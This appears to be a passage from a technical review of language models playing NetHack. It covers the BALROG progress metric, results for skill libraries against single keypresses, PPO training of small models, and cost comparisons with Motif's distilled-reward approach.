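At each step, the model receives a description of the game in words, a map drawn in text characters, and up to 16 past observations, then outputs its next action. If the action is invalid, the software reports this to the model and makes a default move. "Zero-shot" here means that the models get no training on the games and no examples of good play.

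Because NetHack's score is a poor guide to winning, Paglieri and colleagues replaced it with an estimate, from records of human games, of how often players who reached a given dungeon level or experience level went on to win. If $d^*$ is the deepest level an agent reaches and $x^*$ its highest experience level, then

$$\text{progress} = \max\bigl(p_{\text{depth}}(d^*),\ p_{\text{exp}}(x^*)\bigr)$$

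where each $p$ is the estimated chance of winning, as a percentage. A hero who stays at level 1 on both counts gets 0, and a hero who wins gets 100. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of people who reached dungeon level 5 eventually won, and 1% of those who reached experience level 4. An agent that reached both would get 3%.

A progress score of 2% means that the agent has reached a point from which about one human player in fifty went on to win, not that it has completed 2% of the game.

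The measure may also overrate reckless agents. Most people who reach dungeon level 5 have built up a hero who can survive there, but an agent that runs down the stairs with a weak hero gets the same credit, even if it dies on arrival. Taking the larger of the two numbers makes this worse, since a low experience level never lowers the score of an agent that dives deep.

The best model in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview, which averaged 1.57% on NetHack, almost three times the score of the next best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paglieri and colleagues add that Jeurissen and colleagues had also seen zero-shot models struggle greatly with the game earlier that year.

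#### Knowing and doing

The most relevant finding for Motif is what Paglieri and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap". Models often left the dungeon by the stairs soon after the start, which ends the game at once. The same models correctly answered in a separate conversation that this was a terrible move. They also correctly identified that rotten food can kill, but still often died from eating it. Some died of overeating although the prompt advised against it.

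A question about rotten food tells the model which fact is relevant. During a game, the model has to read a long description and recall that fact at the right moment, while also deciding where to walk. Motif asks its annotator direct questions hundreds of thousands of times and uses reinforcement learning to learn when to act. The gap between the models' knowledge and their play therefore supports Motif's design, although Paglieri and colleagues tested whether the models knew the rules, not whether they could compare messages.

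### Skills instead of single keys

In September 2026, Cupiał and colleagues tested how much of language models' failure at NetHack comes from having to choose every keypress. They gave the model 78 skills to choose from, which are Python programs with names such as "explore", "descend_stairs" and "fight_melee". A skill may press dozens of keys, using a stored map and a path-finding routine. It stops early if the hero gets hurt or a new enemy comes within reach, and the language model then chooses again. Jeurissen and colleagues had earlier given language models code-based skills, but did not systematically compare them with single keypresses.

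Cupiał and colleagues ran 14 models zero-shot in three conditions: single keys only, skills only, or both. Every game used a human Valkyrie and ended after at most 5,000 steps. They played 64 games per condition, or 32 for GPT-5 because of its cost. Averages over the 14 models were:

| | Single keys | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
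| Deepest level reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Seven of the models show how widely the results vary:

| Model | Progress, single keys | Progress, skills only | Deepest level, single keys | Deepest level, skills only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.78% | 4.64% | 1.50 | 5.73 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 1.31% | 3.41% | 1.59 | 4.28 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.45% | 3.21% | 1.05 | 4.06 |
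| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.39% | 2.88% | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.76% | 2.24% | 1.05 | 3.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12% | 1.59% | 1.08 | 2.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00% | 0.23% | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Using single keys, GPT-5 did little better than o1-preview had in 2024. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different software and the models saw different amounts of the game's history. GPT-5 was about a year old at the time of these tests, and a newer model might do better.

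The skills contain a lot of human knowledge about NetHack, and their code clearly does much of the playing. But choosing well among them also matters, since all 14 models had the same library and GPT-5 made 20 times as much progress with it as Gemma-3-4B.

The row for Llama-3.1-8B is the most useful for judging Motif's premise. ONI got good labels from a Llama 3.1 model of this size, but when the model played with single keys, it averaged a score of 22 and almost never left the first level. Larger models generally got further as players in the 2026 tests, especially with skills, whereas the size of the annotator had made no significant difference with Llama 3.1.

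On MiniHack, skills raised GPT-5's success rate by 55 percentage points on average. In one task, the hero must find a wand of death and use it on a monster that blocks the way. GPT-5 succeeded in 28% of games with single keys and 97% with skills. It apparently understood the plan in both cases, but mostly failed to carry it out one key at a time.

The skill library doesn't cover every situation, though. In one NetHack game, a guard caught the hero in a vault and demanded that the hero drop the gold there, which no skill in the library can do. GPT-5, which could use both skills and keys in this game, opened some unrelated menus and tried to explore before it pressed the keys to drop 650 gold pieces and walk out. Allowing both skills and keys reduced progress by only 5% compared with skills alone, but more than doubled the cost.

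Even with skills, none of these agents comes close to winning NetHack. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book published in October 2026, includes a student exercise on BALROG in which a high NetHack score is still not the expected result.

### Training the player

The zero-shot results leave open whether the language model would catch up if it, too, could practise. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, with PPO, using the change in game score as the reward. The results for Qwen were:

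| Training | Interface | Score | Progress | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single keys | 36 | 0.29% | 1.17 |
| None | Skills | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| PPO | Single keys | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| PPO | Skills | 675 | 4.36% | 5.51 |
| Imitation, then PPO | Skills | 1,016 | 5.25% | 5.86 |

For the last row, they first trained the model to imitate 1,024 games by the larger Gemma-4-31B. After both kinds of training, a model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-5 with the same skills but neither kind of training. Llama-3.1-8B improved in the same order, reaching a final progress of 4.46%.

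Cupiał and colleagues emphasise that training with skills produced an average gain in dungeon level 7.2 times as large as training with single keys. Their results for the same runs imply a much smaller advantage on other measures, with a gain about 1.5 times as large in progress and about 1.7 times as large in score. The models trained with single keys improved mostly without going down, probably by fighting on the first level or two and gaining experience levels, which count towards progress but not dungeon level.

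The training budget also favours the models with skills. Every training run had the same number of updates and the same number of decisions per update, but a decision that runs a skill covers many game steps, so the models with skills played through more of the game.

These results weaken the strongest version of Motif's premise. A language model can learn to play NetHack's early levels, and it seems to need very little practice. The models learned from at most about 1.1 million decisions (16 decisions in each of 32 rollouts per graphics card, with eight cards and 264 updates), compared with two billion steps for a Motif agent. They needed so few partly because of the language model's existing knowledge and partly because people had written the skills.

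Some evidence suggests that a model loses more of its earlier abilities when trained to act than when trained to judge. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues fine-tuned a model that reads images for a simulated robot task. Training it to describe the scene improved the rewards it gave after only about 100 labelled images, and it kept most of its general abilities. But when they trained it to choose the robot's actions, it lost its earlier knowledge whenever it improved significantly. It is unknown whether the same would happen in NetHack, and Cupiał and colleagues trained only small add-on weights, which may limit the loss.

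### The price of asking at every step

Cost is the more durable argument for distillation. When GPT-5 played one key at a time, it used 13.9 million tokens per game, which cost $50.41 on average. Games lasted at most 5,000 steps, so each key press cost at least a cent on average. At one cent per step, the two billion steps of one Motif training run would cost $20 million. Motif's small policy plays 5,000 steps in a quarter of a second on one graphics card.

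Motif's games cost almost nothing once its agent is trained, but GPT-5 needs no training run, so a fairer comparison includes Motif's upfront compute. At 20,000 steps per second, the recordings take about 139 GPU-hours and training the new agent takes about 28. Labelling takes about 360 more, for a total of roughly 530. If a GPU-hour costs a dollar (an assumed price), this compute costs as much as about ten GPT-5 games with single keys, or about 80 games with skills at $6.44 each.

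The advantage shrinks when the language model playing the game is cheaper. Llama-3.3-70B with skills cost about 10 cents a game, so the same money would buy more than 5,000 games. Someone who wanted a few hundred games of modest quality might reasonably skip the distillation.

These figures don't show which approach plays better today. The 2024 comparison used the same score for both approaches, and in the MaestroMotif experiments a language model choosing the actions also did far worse than Motif. But in both cases the player was an untrained model from 2024 or earlier, without skills. Neither BALROG nor the 2026 experiments with code-based skills included an agent trained on a distilled reward.

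The closest thing to a current comparison is how often GPT-5 with skills and MaestroMotif reached two landmarks. GPT-5 reached the Gnomish Mines in 47% of games and the Oracle in 6%, while MaestroMotif reached them in 46% and 29%. The gap at the Oracle may be a poor measure of relative skill, because MaestroMotif's program was steering towards each place in turn while GPT-5 was playing an ordinary game, and the set-ups differed in other ways.

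A direct test would take little work, because BALROG's measure uses only the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level reached in each game. Klissarov and colleagues already tracked both for Motif's agents in 2023. Running a Motif agent for 64 games as a Valkyrie, with the same 5,000-step limit, would put it on the same scale as the 14 language models.
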